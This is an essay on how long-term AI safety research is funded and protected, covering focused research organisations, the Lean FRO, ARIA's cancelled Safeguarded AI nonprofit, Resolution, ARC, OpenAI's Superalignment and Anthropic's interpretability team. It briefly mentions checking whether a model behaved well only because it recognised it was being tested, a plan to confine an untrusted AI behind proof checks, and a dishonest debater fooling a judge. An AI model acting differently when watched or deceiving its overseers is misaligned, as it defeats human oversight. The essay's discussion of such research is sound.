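Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, the American nonprofit behind the focused research organisation (FRO) model, in 2021. They looked for problems that a team of 10 to 30 people could solve in three to seven years for $20–50 million, according to *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, 2025). At the midpoints of those ranges, an FRO costs about $350,000 per person per year, including equipment, which is nearly twice what MATS pays for its extensions.

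University laboratories rarely have enough engineers for such work, and companies have little reason to build a tool that everyone can use for free. Wu (2023), in *Focused Research Organizations*, describes the results as "neither profitable nor publishable". E11 Bio, one of Convergent's FROs, is trying to make mapping the brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper. Another has found a way to analyse the proteins in nearly 30 times as many samples at once.

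Convergent acts as a parent organisation to its FROs, sitting on their boards, dealing with funders and providing some of their administration. From the start, it asks each FRO to plan where its work will go when the term ends, such as to a permanent foundation, a government body or a company. Convergent has secured almost $400 million from more than 30 funders, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive 10m from XTX Markets founder Alex Gerko*.

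### From fixed milestones to go/no-go points

Convergent first copied its milestones from DARPA, the American defence research agency, which writes specific numerical goals into its contracts. This worked badly because a team can't easily predict what it should have achieved three years from now, and it learns most from attempts that fail. Start-ups were no better as a model, because they measure progress by sales, users and new investment, which are poor indicators of whether a scientific instrument will work.

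Marblestone and colleagues now recommend a fixed overall aim with intermediate goals that can change. Teams revise their short-term goals several times a year and use go/no-go points to test the project's premise. Convergent Research's *About FROs* still describes milestones as "pre-specified, quantifiable", so founders should ask each funder which approach it expects.

A go/no-go point can save a lot of money. Suppose an FRO wants to build the archive of AI failures that Chen and colleagues' forecasting idea would need. The full project would take 48 person-years and cost $16.8 million. In the first year, four people spend $1.4 million finding out whether records from two generations of models help predict the failures of a third. If there is an even chance that they don't, being able to stop at that point saves an average of $7.7 million.

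If the project stopped, the four people would lose their jobs, and in the lemonade experiment the threat of dismissal discouraged exploration. Paying them for another six months would cost $700,000 if the project stopped, or $350,000 on average after allowing for the chance that it continues. The average cost is under 5% of the expected saving, so an FRO with a go/no-go point can easily afford this phase-down.

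The test also has to assess the premise, not how productive the staff look. If the records predict nothing, the four people have done their job by finding this out. A funder who treats that result as poor performance will encourage the next team to choose a test it is sure to pass.

Convergent's advice on money is harder to follow. It tells FROs to secure as much of their budget as possible at the start, because raising more midway is difficult, but it would also like funders to pay for small first stages that test whether a full FRO is practical. A founder can get both if the funders commit the whole sum at the start and agree in writing what first-stage result will release the rest.

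### The Lean FRO

The FRO closest to AI safety maintains Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Lean can also check proofs about software, including software written by AI, so a user can rely on a proof that a program has some property without trusting the AI that wrote the program.

Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013. For several years the only other person adding code was a student, Sebastian Ullrich. Convergent approached them in 2021, and they launched the FRO in 2023 with funding that included $5 million from Simons Foundation International. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), de Moura says that Lean had been a research project until then, and "we were writing papers". As Lean gained users, they expected a better product, and he says it would have been impossible to run without the funding.

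Since then, the FRO has mostly done work that earns few academic rewards. According to *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026), it had issued 25 releases by January 2026. It had also halved the memory needed to open Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. More than 50 university courses were using the language, and its other users included Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

In July 2026 somebody published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the small program that checks every proof. Another researcher identified the bug three days later, and de Moura submitted a fix the same day, according to the timeline from Openwall (2026). An independent checker called nanoda didn't have that bug. But it had a different one, and a malicious proof could exploit the two together to pass both checkers, according to Lean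 FRO's *The Lean Language Reference*. The FRO responded by investing in more independent checkers and planning simple commands that let any user run them.

Those checkers were soon used on a much larger proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known problem in mathematics, as 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading 1,000 lines an hour would need more than eight working years to read it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that within a day dozens of people had compiled the proof and several checkers by different programmers had accepted it. Two tools also confirmed that it proved the correct statement.

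This is an impressive record for three years, but Lean had a head start. By the end of 2021, it had helped check a difficult new proof by the mathematician Peter Scholze, and a donor had given Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a centre devoted to Lean. The FRO improved a tool that people already wanted, so its success doesn't show that a new team could build an equally useful safety tool from nothing in five years.

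Lean is also useful for making AI more capable. Google DeepMind used it to reach silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the start-up Harmonic used it to reach gold-medal level a year later. A safety funder would have to weigh this against the benefit of being able to check what AI systems produce.

The Lean FRO has to support itself by August 2028, when it plans to become a foundation. It had 19 members in 2026. At $350,000 each, they would cost about $6.7 million a year, though the true figure may be lower because de Moura also works for Amazon. Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* promises enough money for about 16 days at that rate. An endowment would need about $166 million to cover the full amount each year. Lean probably has enough wealthy users to raise the money, but a tool used mainly by safety researchers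 might not.

### Tools, datasets and theory

An FRO replaces the pressure to publish with goals and an end date. This usually works well for building a tool. Halving Lean's memory use, for example, is a clear goal, and anyone can check whether the team has met it. A team building a tool is also less likely to drift to a proxy problem, because users will complain if the tool doesn't do what they need.

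The theorem about debate between AI systems would suit a focused research organisation much less well, because the theorists may still be choosing definitions after a year. If their managers count lemmas, the theorists can always raise the count by proving lemmas about a simpler problem. A go/no-go decision at month 12 could close the project before anyone learned whether the approach worked.

Theoretical research rarely needs an FRO's budget or staff, because ten people can't choose a good definition ten times as fast as one. At MATS's extension rates, the $20 million that a small FRO costs would support 35 theorists for three years each, and they could try many different approaches.

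ARIA funded the theoretical part of its Safeguarded AI programme through separate grants to 22 projects, one of them led by Vanessa Kosoy, who co-developed infra-Bayesianism at MIRI. The theorists are supposed to contribute to one dissertation-length document that defines new languages for describing AI systems and their safety requirements. Other teams then turn those languages into software. A safety FRO could divide its work similarly, with outside researchers proving theorems and its own staff building software to test the theorems' assumptions in real training runs.

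The failure archive is a better candidate. It needs engineers, it has to use the same tests for several years, and it may produce few interesting papers until it covers several generations of models.

The planned end helps the funder but can harm the staff. Someone who joins a five-year FRO in its fourth year has a one-year job and may leave without papers to show a university. Marblestone and colleagues report that recruitment has not been an obstacle, although FROs struggle to match the largest technology companies' pay for some senior posts. But they run the organisation that recruits these staff, and they don't report where staff went when an FRO ended, which would be better evidence about career risk.

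Another weakness of tools is that AI may learn to do the same job before the organisation has finished them. ARIA came to expect this to happen to the nonprofit it was planning to fund.

### ARIA's £18 million organisation

Safeguarded AI was originally meant to let people use a powerful AI without having to trust it. Experts would write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid, and state what counted as safe. The powerful AI, kept in a secure facility, would design a controller for the grid and supply a proof that the controller met the safety requirements. Other software would check the proof before anyone used the controller.

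ARIA planned to put all the machine-learning research for its Safeguarded AI programme into one nonprofit, with an £18 million award running from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, but it later cancelled the award. ARIA didn't call the nonprofit a focused research organisation, though the plan had most of the features of one. The main difference was that ARIA wanted the organisation to continue after the grant.

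ARIA opened the funded proposal phase in April 2025, with £1 million to share between up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time people. It called for full proposals in June, with a deadline of 1 October, and teams without a first-phase grant could also apply. For-profit companies could not apply, and universities could not host the work directly, because ARIA didn't expect either to meet its standards for governance and security. Both could set up an affiliated nonprofit with its own board.

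Applicants had up to 10 pages for their technical plans and up to 40 for the organisation. They had to explain how the board would resist pressure for profit, how they would keep their results from leaking and where they would find money after 2027. ARIA also required at least £3.6 million in pledges from other funders, which could be conditional on winning the ARIA grant. It was more flexible about the research itself, and encouraged applicants to list many directions, "knowing that you will want to drop most of them".

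The timetable would have been difficult even for a strong team. A new nonprofit would have had to hire researchers, build a secure facility and do the research in two years. Other teams in the programme were due to finish the software the nonprofit depended on in August or September 2027, about four months before its grant ended.

The programme's director, David Dalrymple, cancelled the award shortly before the October deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary models would soon have many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop, so a dedicated team would add much less.

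Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would probably select nobody. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible. He quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's software tools. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, has given a second reason for the change. The original plan depended partly on governments agreeing that powerful AI should operate only behind checks of this kind, and ARIA had come to think they were unlikely to agree in time. It decided to concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

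In late 2026 ARIA's programme was inviting teams to build secure software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week sprints, though their funding may last longer, and a separate team attacks each finished system to find weaknesses. Short cycles suit this work because an attack can expose a mistake within days. But ARIA had already committed all the money for tools and theory by May, so a newcomer whose work might show nothing for a year had little left to apply for.

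### Good judgement and a broken expectation

Dalrymple's forecast has held up well for software. In February 2026 a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression program, into Lean and proved the new version correct. The AI had no special training in proving theorems, and "this was not expected to be possible yet", according to de Moura's Minnesota talk *Lean* (2026). In a current Lean FRO project, people write the specifications for algebra software and AI agents write the programs and proofs. An organisation that had spent 2026 training specialised models for such work might well have wasted much of its money.

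The forecast is harder to assess for physical systems. Better general models haven't removed the problem of proving that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. In its May 2026 plan, ARIA still described this as possibly intractable by direct methods, and it was looking for indirect ones.

They also don't provide the institution that ARIA had wanted. Most of the application was about creating a nonprofit with strong security and a board that would put the public first. Faster AI progress arguably made such a body more valuable, since the same abilities would otherwise emerge inside companies. Dalrymple's explanation covers the research but not this loss. Ammann's second reason partly addresses the loss, because an organisation designed for a world with international agreement would have had less to do without it.

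On balance, the decision about the money looks sound. Two years was too short for the original plan, the evidence had changed, and stopping before the award was far cheaper than closing an organisation that had already hired 20 people. Stopping early was also kinder to applicants than letting them wait until November for a competition that would probably have no winner.

Whether ARIA broke a commitment depends on what applicants could reasonably expect. It had no contract with a winner, and it had warned in April that it "may choose to fund zero teams". But that warning applied if ARIA lacked confidence in all of the teams, so applicants could fairly assume that it would read their proposals first. It apparently stopped before doing so. By then, teams with the first grants had spent about three months on their plans, others had worked without pay, and all had been asking donors for at least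 £3.6 million.

ARIA could have avoided some of this. Dalrymple based the decision to cancel on a trend across four or five models over a year, so part of the evidence must have been available when ARIA opened the second call in June. ARIA could have stated then what level of AI progress would make it cancel, and when it would check. The September decision would then have been a go/no-go point that everyone knew about in advance.

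So ARIA showed good judgement in cancelling the project but, in a limited sense, broke a commitment to the people who applied. That broken commitment matters beyond this case because, as in Manso's model, people respond to what they expect a funder to do later. A researcher who has seen ARIA drop an £18 million plan after a short conversation and a call will hesitate to leave a secure job for the next one. ARIA may then get more applications from people already backed by an organisation, and fewer from the new founding teams it said it wanted.

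The Lean FRO has also changed its plans because of AI. In September 2026 it switched from yearly plans to six-month ones because the field was moving too fast to plan a year ahead. It decided against building better debugging tools because AI agents were already very good at finding bugs. It is still allowing time for a difficult redesign of Lean's compiler, with a design period first and no programming until 2027. Its funders had backed an organisation with a broad aim, so its leaders could drop a project without ending anyone's funding. ARIA's applicants had no such protection because the organisation didn't exist yet.

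### The founder residency

ARIA has supported FROs more directly through a residency for founders, which Convergent ran. According to Convergent Research's *Call for Focused Research Organizations (FROs) in the UK*, the residency offered six months of training and planning, then a chance to pitch for full funding. Nearly 100 teams applied and five took part.

One of the five teams was working on hardware for trustworthy AI, which Marblestone and colleagues describe as "hardware-enabled governance systems". Such hardware might, for example, let an inspector confirm what a chip is being used for without relying on its owner's word. The other teams were working on corals, brain mapping, ecological forecasting and environmental data. All five subjects were on the programme for Convergent Research's *UK FRO Residency Symposium*, a pitch day in London in December 2025.

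*One year of Activation Partners* (Shah, 2026) reports that ARIA had chosen two teams by February 2026. Convergent Research (2026) announced their launch in April. Meridial is building a microscope system to track connections in the brains of living animals, and Echo Labs is developing ways to measure and forecast the condition of ecosystems, so neither works on AI safety.

The hardware team doesn't seem to have launched an FRO or announced what it did next. In December 2026, ARIA's *Activation Partners* still credited Convergent with only two British FROs. This is weak evidence about ARIA's interest in safety, because picking two of the five teams at random would have left out the hardware team 60% of the time. The team may also have found another funder, joined a company or decided that the idea wasn't practical, which a residency is partly meant to test.

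| Organisation | Planned term | Money | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean FRO | Five years, to August 2028 | Several donors, including $5 million from Simons Foundation International | Working, and due to become a foundation |
| ARIA's machine-learning nonprofit | Two years, to the end of 2027 | £18 million, plus at least £3.6 million from others | Cancelled before the award |
| Meridial | 36 months | £14 million at first | Launched in April 2026 |
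| Echo Labs | 25 months | £7 million at first | Launched in April 2026 |

The terms for the last two FROs come from ARIA's list of grants to Convergent, matched by size. Each grant is exactly 10% larger than the sum announced for its FRO, so the difference may pay for Convergent's support. A founder should budget for a cost like this. The terms are short by Convergent's own standard of three to seven years. With 25 months of funding, Echo Labs will have to start looking for more money or a permanent home about a year and a half after it opens.

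### Terms for a safety FRO

No FRO devoted to AI safety seems to exist yet, though Convergent has said it is investigating how FROs could help with controlling AI systems. A founder can avoid some of ARIA's difficulties by agreeing on a few terms before anyone resigns.

The funders should put the whole budget where they can't easily take it back, such as with a parent nonprofit like Convergent. The agreement should name the one or two test results that would stop the project and give the date of each test. It should also list outside events that would justify stopping or changing course, such as a company releasing an equivalent tool for free. For the failure archive, such an event might be a developer publishing its own complete records. After hearing from the staff, the board should decide whether one of these events has happened. Before stopping the project, it should consider whether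 the team could do something else towards the same aim.

Someone has to maintain the tool or dataset after the FRO closes, so the founder should estimate that cost in the first year. Keeping the archive open might take two people and cost about $700,000 a year. Five years of that would add $3.5 million to the original $16.8 million. If no university, company or government body has agreed to pay by the middle of the term, the FRO can still set aside some of its own money.

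The founder also needs to protect people who join late. A contract could guarantee everyone at least 18 months of pay from the day they start, even if the FRO closes sooner. For two people who join a year before the end, the extra six months would cost about $350,000. Without it, they would have to start looking for their next job almost as soon as they had learned how the tool worked.

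## Protecting long-term work inside a larger organisation

When a focused research organisation closes, everyone in it needs a new job. An employer with several long-term projects can move people from a failed project to one that is still running. Suppose it has five teams of ten and closes one. If 15% of the other 40 staff leave in a normal year, six jobs open up, and any growth adds more. Most of the closed team could therefore admit that their approach had failed and keep their salaries.

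This works less well when several projects fail together. If five independent projects each have an even chance of failing within three years, the chance that at least four will fail is about one in five. Projects that share a funder or a method are more likely to fail together. Some specialists would also find it hard to move, because a mathematician who has spent years on one theory may be a beginner in another.

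An employer that can move people between projects can also take them off long-term work that is going well. If managers borrow a theorist four times a year to help test a new model, and each job takes three weeks plus another week to get back into the mathematics, the theorist loses 16 weeks a year. A theorem that needs 24 months of work then takes almost 35, although nobody decided to delay it.

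### Resolution

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at AISI, launched Resolution in mid-2026 with colleagues from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus. They first called it Sequent but changed the name two weeks later because, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, a new start-up already had that name.

The founders wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley, and hoped to raise $100–150 million at first. Coefficient Giving granted $160 million, and Resolution reports that the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

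Timaeus had been a remote-first group that worked mainly through online seminars and a chat server. Its head of research, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment at a nonprofit funded by successive grants. Inside Resolution, he and his colleagues no longer have to win each grant themselves.

Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that Resolution's first research areas would be learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy. Scalable oversight means supervising AI on work that people can't judge unaided. Personas are sets of traits that tend to appear together in a model's behaviour. Resolution doesn't expect every area to succeed, and a proof that some alignment method can't work would count as a success.

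One problem in scalable oversight shows why this research needs patience. At OpenAI, Irving hired Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes found and fixed several ways for a dishonest debater to win, then got stuck on one. The dishonest debater could make a long, plausible argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate. If the honest debater said there was probably a mistake somewhere, the dishonest one could reply that a real mistake would be easy to point out. Irving says there is still no good solution. He has continued to work on the subject since those experiments, at DeepMind, AISI and now Resolution.

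The founders favour one large organisation because they think partial results in one area can be useful in another. For example, learning theorists might work out whether training can reach the safe equilibrium that a debate theorem describes. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive in two to three years. If separate groups share ideas only every six months, they will have about four to six exchanges in that time, as many as people in the same building can have in a week.

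The research directors who run these areas will report to Irving, so their independence depends on him and on whoever succeeds him. Resolution gives two reasons for not joining an AI company, even though a company could have offered better access to models and stronger security. The founders think they can warn people more loudly from outside if the research turns up only obstacles. They also think researchers who join a company to try something different find it hard not to get drawn into urgent safety work.

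Irving thinks the companies do so little theory because they have learned, from their own experience and from decades of earlier machine learning, that experiments work, and because each new success makes it harder to try anything else. He accepts that they might be right.

Resolution admits its own staff could feel the same pull. It plans to build the idea of a varied portfolio into its culture from the start and to support other independent groups. Neither measure would stop a director from moving people to urgent work, and there will always be urgent work at an organisation whose leader expects superintelligence so soon. Resolution also doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, so it won't protect the newcomers who face the shortest deadlines.

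The grant may not last as long as its size suggests. If Resolution had 60 staff at an assumed $500,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $30 million a year. In October, *Import AI 478*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, reported that one Resolution project had used about $135,000 of AI model time in a week (Clark, 2026). Ten projects like that each month would add $16 million a year. At $46 million a year, the $108 million that carries no conditions would last about 2.3 years and the full $160 million about 3.5. Resolution will spend less while it grows to 60 people, but it will still need another large grant before many of its long-term projects finish.

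Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that Resolution had an office and almost 30 staff after its first couple of months. The notice also advertised for an operations chief whose duties would include helping to sustain a "culture of celebrating negative research results".

The project Clark described was a computer-checked proof of resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. The theorem shows how to turn shapes with sharp points and crossings into smooth ones, and singular learning theory relies on it. A researcher worked with AI agents on a 112-page plan, then put one agent in charge of others that did the mathematics and wrote about 600,000 lines of Lean. Resolution has since used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory.

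The agents' week of work was impressive, but they were formalising a known theorem with settled definitions, so they didn't have to choose their own. If agents can do this in a week, theorists may be tempted to spend their time on work that agents do well, which would be a new way of drifting to a proxy problem.

### One agenda at the Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. ARC has worked mostly on one theoretical question: how to explain a neural network's behaviour well enough to predict when it will go wrong. It also housed a team that did more urgent work, testing AI models for dangerous abilities. That team later became a separate nonprofit, METR, so that the theorists could carry on as before.

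The simplest way to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic is to run it on random inputs and count, but this is impractical if catastrophes are very rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it. Someone who knew how the three events combined could estimate each one separately with about a million runs and multiply the results.

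ARC wants a general method for using structure in this way. If a network's output has variance σ², averaging n random runs gives an expected squared error of σ²/n. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that an algorithm can always do at least this well, in about the same computing time, by reasoning from the network's structure. The algorithm needs an explanation of that structure, but the explanation can't be much larger than the network.

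In an early version of the conjecture, the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC fixed this by requiring the algorithm to answer randomly chosen questions about the network. ARC conjectures only that the algorithm can match sampling, because some networks have no structure to exploit. It expects the same algorithm to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

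ARC took several years to reach this version of the problem. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues asked whether a general theory of such estimates was possible. Other researchers then tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs directly and found that methods using a model's internals beat naive sampling. *Low probability estimation* reports that the team then turned to theory about simpler networks. ARC says the narrower goal has led to its fastest progress since at least 2022.

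By the end of 2025, ARC had algorithms that were competitive with sampling on several problems in pure mathematics, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* extended this work to a simple kind of neural network with many neurons in each layer. ARC's method used no random samples and was substantially more efficient than sampling, in theory and in experiments. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve the method.

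These networks were untrained, with random settings. The result therefore supports the idea that structure can replace sampling, but gives little evidence about whether anyone can find an explanation for what a large trained model has learned. Christiano calls finding such an explanation the much riskier part of the agenda and gives it less than an even chance of working. ARC hopes that, if it works, finding the explanation will take no longer than training the model, which would roughly double the cost.

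Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he considers ARC's approach the best single backup. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He thinks the next few years of its work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the agenda fails, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

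ARC could not have made that last promise in 2022, when it didn't have a claim precise enough to test. A funder who stopped after a year or two would have missed the results of 2025 and 2026. But more pressure might have led ARC to a testable question sooner.

ARC's staff have less to fall back on than Resolution's. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that one to ten researchers work on the agenda full-time. If the agenda failed, ARC would have to find a new purpose or let them go. But ARC has no product release or other research division that could draw its theorists away from this work. Resolution is interested in the same kind of work, so it might hire some of them if ARC let them go, which would give them part of the security of a larger employer.

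### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement.

OpenAI never made clear whether the team would get the promised computing power evenly over the four years or mostly at the end, according to sources in a May 2024 Fortune investigation. The promise also covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total grew 2.5-fold each year, an amount equal to 20% of it at the start would be 8% after one year and about 1% after three, so the promise would have become much easier to keep.

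In its best-known paper, published in December 2023, the Superalignment team posed the problem of weak-to-strong supervision that Anthropic's AI agents later worked on. But Fortune's sources said the team never got close to the 20% of computing power it was promised, and OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Sutskever left the same week. Ten months into the team's four-year plan, OpenAI dissolved it and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

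There doesn't seem to be any public record of how much computing power the team received, so the evidence for the shortfall is Leike's statement and Fortune's anonymous sources. These accounts agree, and Leike was in a position to know.

The team had also lost much of its influence inside the company. In November 2023, Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost his board seat. A research team that depends on one powerful sponsor can lose its protection over a dispute unrelated to its results.

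Most of the researchers could still find work, and Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. The promise failed to protect the research plan, which depended more on a large, predictable supply of computing power than on secure salaries.

### Safe Superintelligence

A month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said SSI would make only one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would keep its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

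Investors gave SSI about $3 billion over the next year, nearly 19 times as much as Resolution's grant, and valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. By late 2025 it had sold nothing, so it was in fact protected from customers' demands. According to press reports, it had also rejected a takeover approach from Meta, but Gross left to join Meta that summer and Sutskever became SSI's chief executive.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that November, Sutskever said SSI might release something before superintelligence after all. His reasons were that superintelligence might take a long time and that people would benefit from seeing powerful AI in use. These are reasonable, but the change shows that the commitment lasts only as long as SSI's leaders agree with it. Investors who bought shares at such a high price will also expect a product eventually.

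SSI had published no research by then, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of its work was about safety or whether any of it was succeeding. Outsiders couldn't judge MIRI's secret programme either, but MIRI told its donors when the programme failed. A company that hopes to raise more money has a strong reason not to disclose such a failure.

### Interpretability at Anthropic

Chris Olah studied the internal workings of neural networks at Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic in 2021. His team there has continued this work ever since, trying to learn what a model is computing from its internal activity.

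In 2022 the team used tiny models to show how a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. This explained why studying neurons one at a time had been confusing. In October 2023 the team separated 512 neurons in a very small language model into more than 4,000 features, many of which people could recognise as single concepts. Seven months later the team found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling. By September 2025, Anthropic was using the team's methods in pre-release safety tests, for instance to study whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well only because it recognised it was being tested.

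Olah is a founder of Anthropic, so the team has had a sponsor who is hard to remove. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said publicly that he wants interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, so abandoning the work would be embarrassing. But the research also needed less protection than work on a theorem about debate does, because it produced an informative result roughly every year, and each result gave Anthropic a reason to fund the next.

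The equivalent team at Google DeepMind changed its priorities in 2025. In March it cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, the method Anthropic used to find millions of features, after finding that simpler techniques were better at detecting harmful requests. Later that year it announced a more pragmatic approach, with more emphasis on problems where researchers can measure progress on today's models. This could be a sensible response to poor results or the drift towards tractable problems that Wentworth describes. Anthropic's team might also have changed direction if its method had failed the same tests in 2023.

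### Who could break each promise

| Commitment | Who could break it | What it would cost them | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy for Resolution's directors | Resolution's leaders, or Coefficient Giving by cutting off money | Directors could leave and take their teams; the funder would lose much of its investment | Too early to tell |
| ARC's single agenda | ARC's leaders or its funders | ARC would lose its main purpose and probably some of its staff | Continuing after about five years |
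| Computing power for Superalignment | OpenAI's leaders | Bad publicity and the loss of senior researchers | OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months |
| SSI's freedom from commercial pressure | SSI's leaders, perhaps under pressure from investors | Damage to their reputation and the loss of staff who joined for the mission | No product by late 2025, but a possible change of plan |
| Interpretability at Anthropic | Anthropic's leaders | A conflict with a co-founder, and the loss of a tool they use in safety tests | Continuing since 2021 |

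No researcher in these cases had a clear way to force the employer to keep its promise. The cases differ mostly in what the employer would lose by breaking it. ARC would have little left without its agenda, and Anthropic would lose work it uses. OpenAI could immediately put the promised computing power to profitable use, while the resignations and bad press came only later.

A company that wants researchers to trust its promise can make the promise harder to break. It could state the computing power in chip-hours per quarter, to avoid disputes about what 20% means, and let the team publish how much it received. It could also agree to pay the team's members for a year if it closes the team early. For 20 people at an assumed $500,000 each, that would be $10 million. A large AI company could easily afford this, so the payment would do more to protect the researchers than to deter the company.

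There also needs to be a limit on how much of researchers' time managers can borrow. A contract could allow up to five weeks per researcher each year and extend the protected term by any weeks beyond that. The theorist who lost 16 weeks a year would then get 11 of them back.

Resolution could protect its slower projects through its next grant agreement. If a funder gave another $108 million and reserved a fifth for work not expected to produce results in the first two years, that $21.6 million could employ ten theorists for more than four years at the same assumed cost. The directors could still drop a theory that wasn't working, but they would have to spend the money on another slow project rather than on urgent work.

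## Judging whether the protection worked

Suppose the theorist working on debate reaches the end of a three-year grant without a theorem. The grant may still have succeeded. To judge that, the funder has to ask whether the theorist took up a harder problem, whether work on that problem advanced, and whether the theorist would have done the same work without the grant.

Different tests of whether the protection worked can give different answers. Steven Byrnes moved to a harder problem during his years at Astera but hasn't solved it. He was already doing safety research in his spare time, so he might eventually have reached that problem without the funding.

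### Measures that don't need a final result

At the start of a grant, the researcher can write a page stating the question, what would count as an answer and which assumptions would make an answer worthless. After two years the researcher writes a new page, and two outside specialists compare the two. They should ask whether a full answer to the new question would also answer the old one, and what is missing if it wouldn't. They also need to know the reason for each change, because the researcher may have found that the original question made no sense.

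The list of failed approaches can show whether research on the problem advanced, but its length is a poor measure of progress. At the start, a funder can ask the specialists to estimate roughly how likely each planned approach is to work. Ruling out one approach they gave a 30% chance is more useful than ruling out ten they gave a 1% chance each.

Some failures are also useful. The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* describes failed experiments that produced new methods, and null results that changed the next grant proposal. Most monitoring systems miss these benefits because they count publications and citations.

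The funder can also ask other groups whether they have used the researcher's definitions, counterexamples or tools, and what they would have done without them. This measure tends to favour work on popular problems. Theory can also take years to be used, so a lack of use at year two proves little. It is useless for secret work such as MIRI's private programme.

It is harder to tell whether the researcher would have done the same work anyway, because nobody can observe the same person under both a short contract and a long one. A simple first step is to ask every applicant for a one-year plan and a three-year plan. If both describe the same work, the extra time probably won't change much. Applicants may exaggerate the difference to win a longer grant, so the panel shouldn't see the plans until it has made its decision.

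### Why a few cases prove little

If five independent projects each have a 10% chance of success, all five will fail 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. If each has a 20% chance, all five will still fail 33% of the time. A funder who initially thought the two rates equally likely should therefore be only 64% confident in the lower one after five failures. Learning that at least one of the five succeeded is similarly weak evidence, and should leave the funder 62% confident in the higher rate.

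Now suppose a funder wants to know whether long grants double the rate of important results from 10% to 20%. By the usual statistical standards, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of researchers needed in each group is

[1.96 × √(2 × 0.15 × 0.85) + 0.84 × √(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8)]² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 199,

where 0.15 is the average of the two rates. The study therefore needs about 400 people, half of them on long grants.

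The fellowship schemes described earlier have supported 206 people. Of these, 127 hold AI2050 awards, often for work with other aims, and most of the rest are doctoral students, who often had long-term funding anyway. Staff at places like MIRI and ARC would add some relevant cases, but hardly enough to bring the total to 200. Funders also chose these people for their promise, so comparing them with everyone else would have the same selection problem as the Howard Hughes study.

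### How well experts judge proposals

A funder who can't wait for results might ask experts which projects look best. TASTE (Baig et al., August 2026), which asked models to choose between safety proposals, also measured how often experienced researchers agree with one another.

A model wrote 135 proposals based on questions behind real projects from a four-month fellowship. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read and scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

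When the researchers worked alone, they agreed on which of two proposals they preferred only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion by itself didn't help much. Agreement rose to 68% only for scores that researchers had revised after discussion and held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals, with an estimated 77% agreement. A more conventional calculation gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

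The 77% describes cases where one researcher was sure and saw a large gap. A grant panel has to decide on many proposals that are much closer together.

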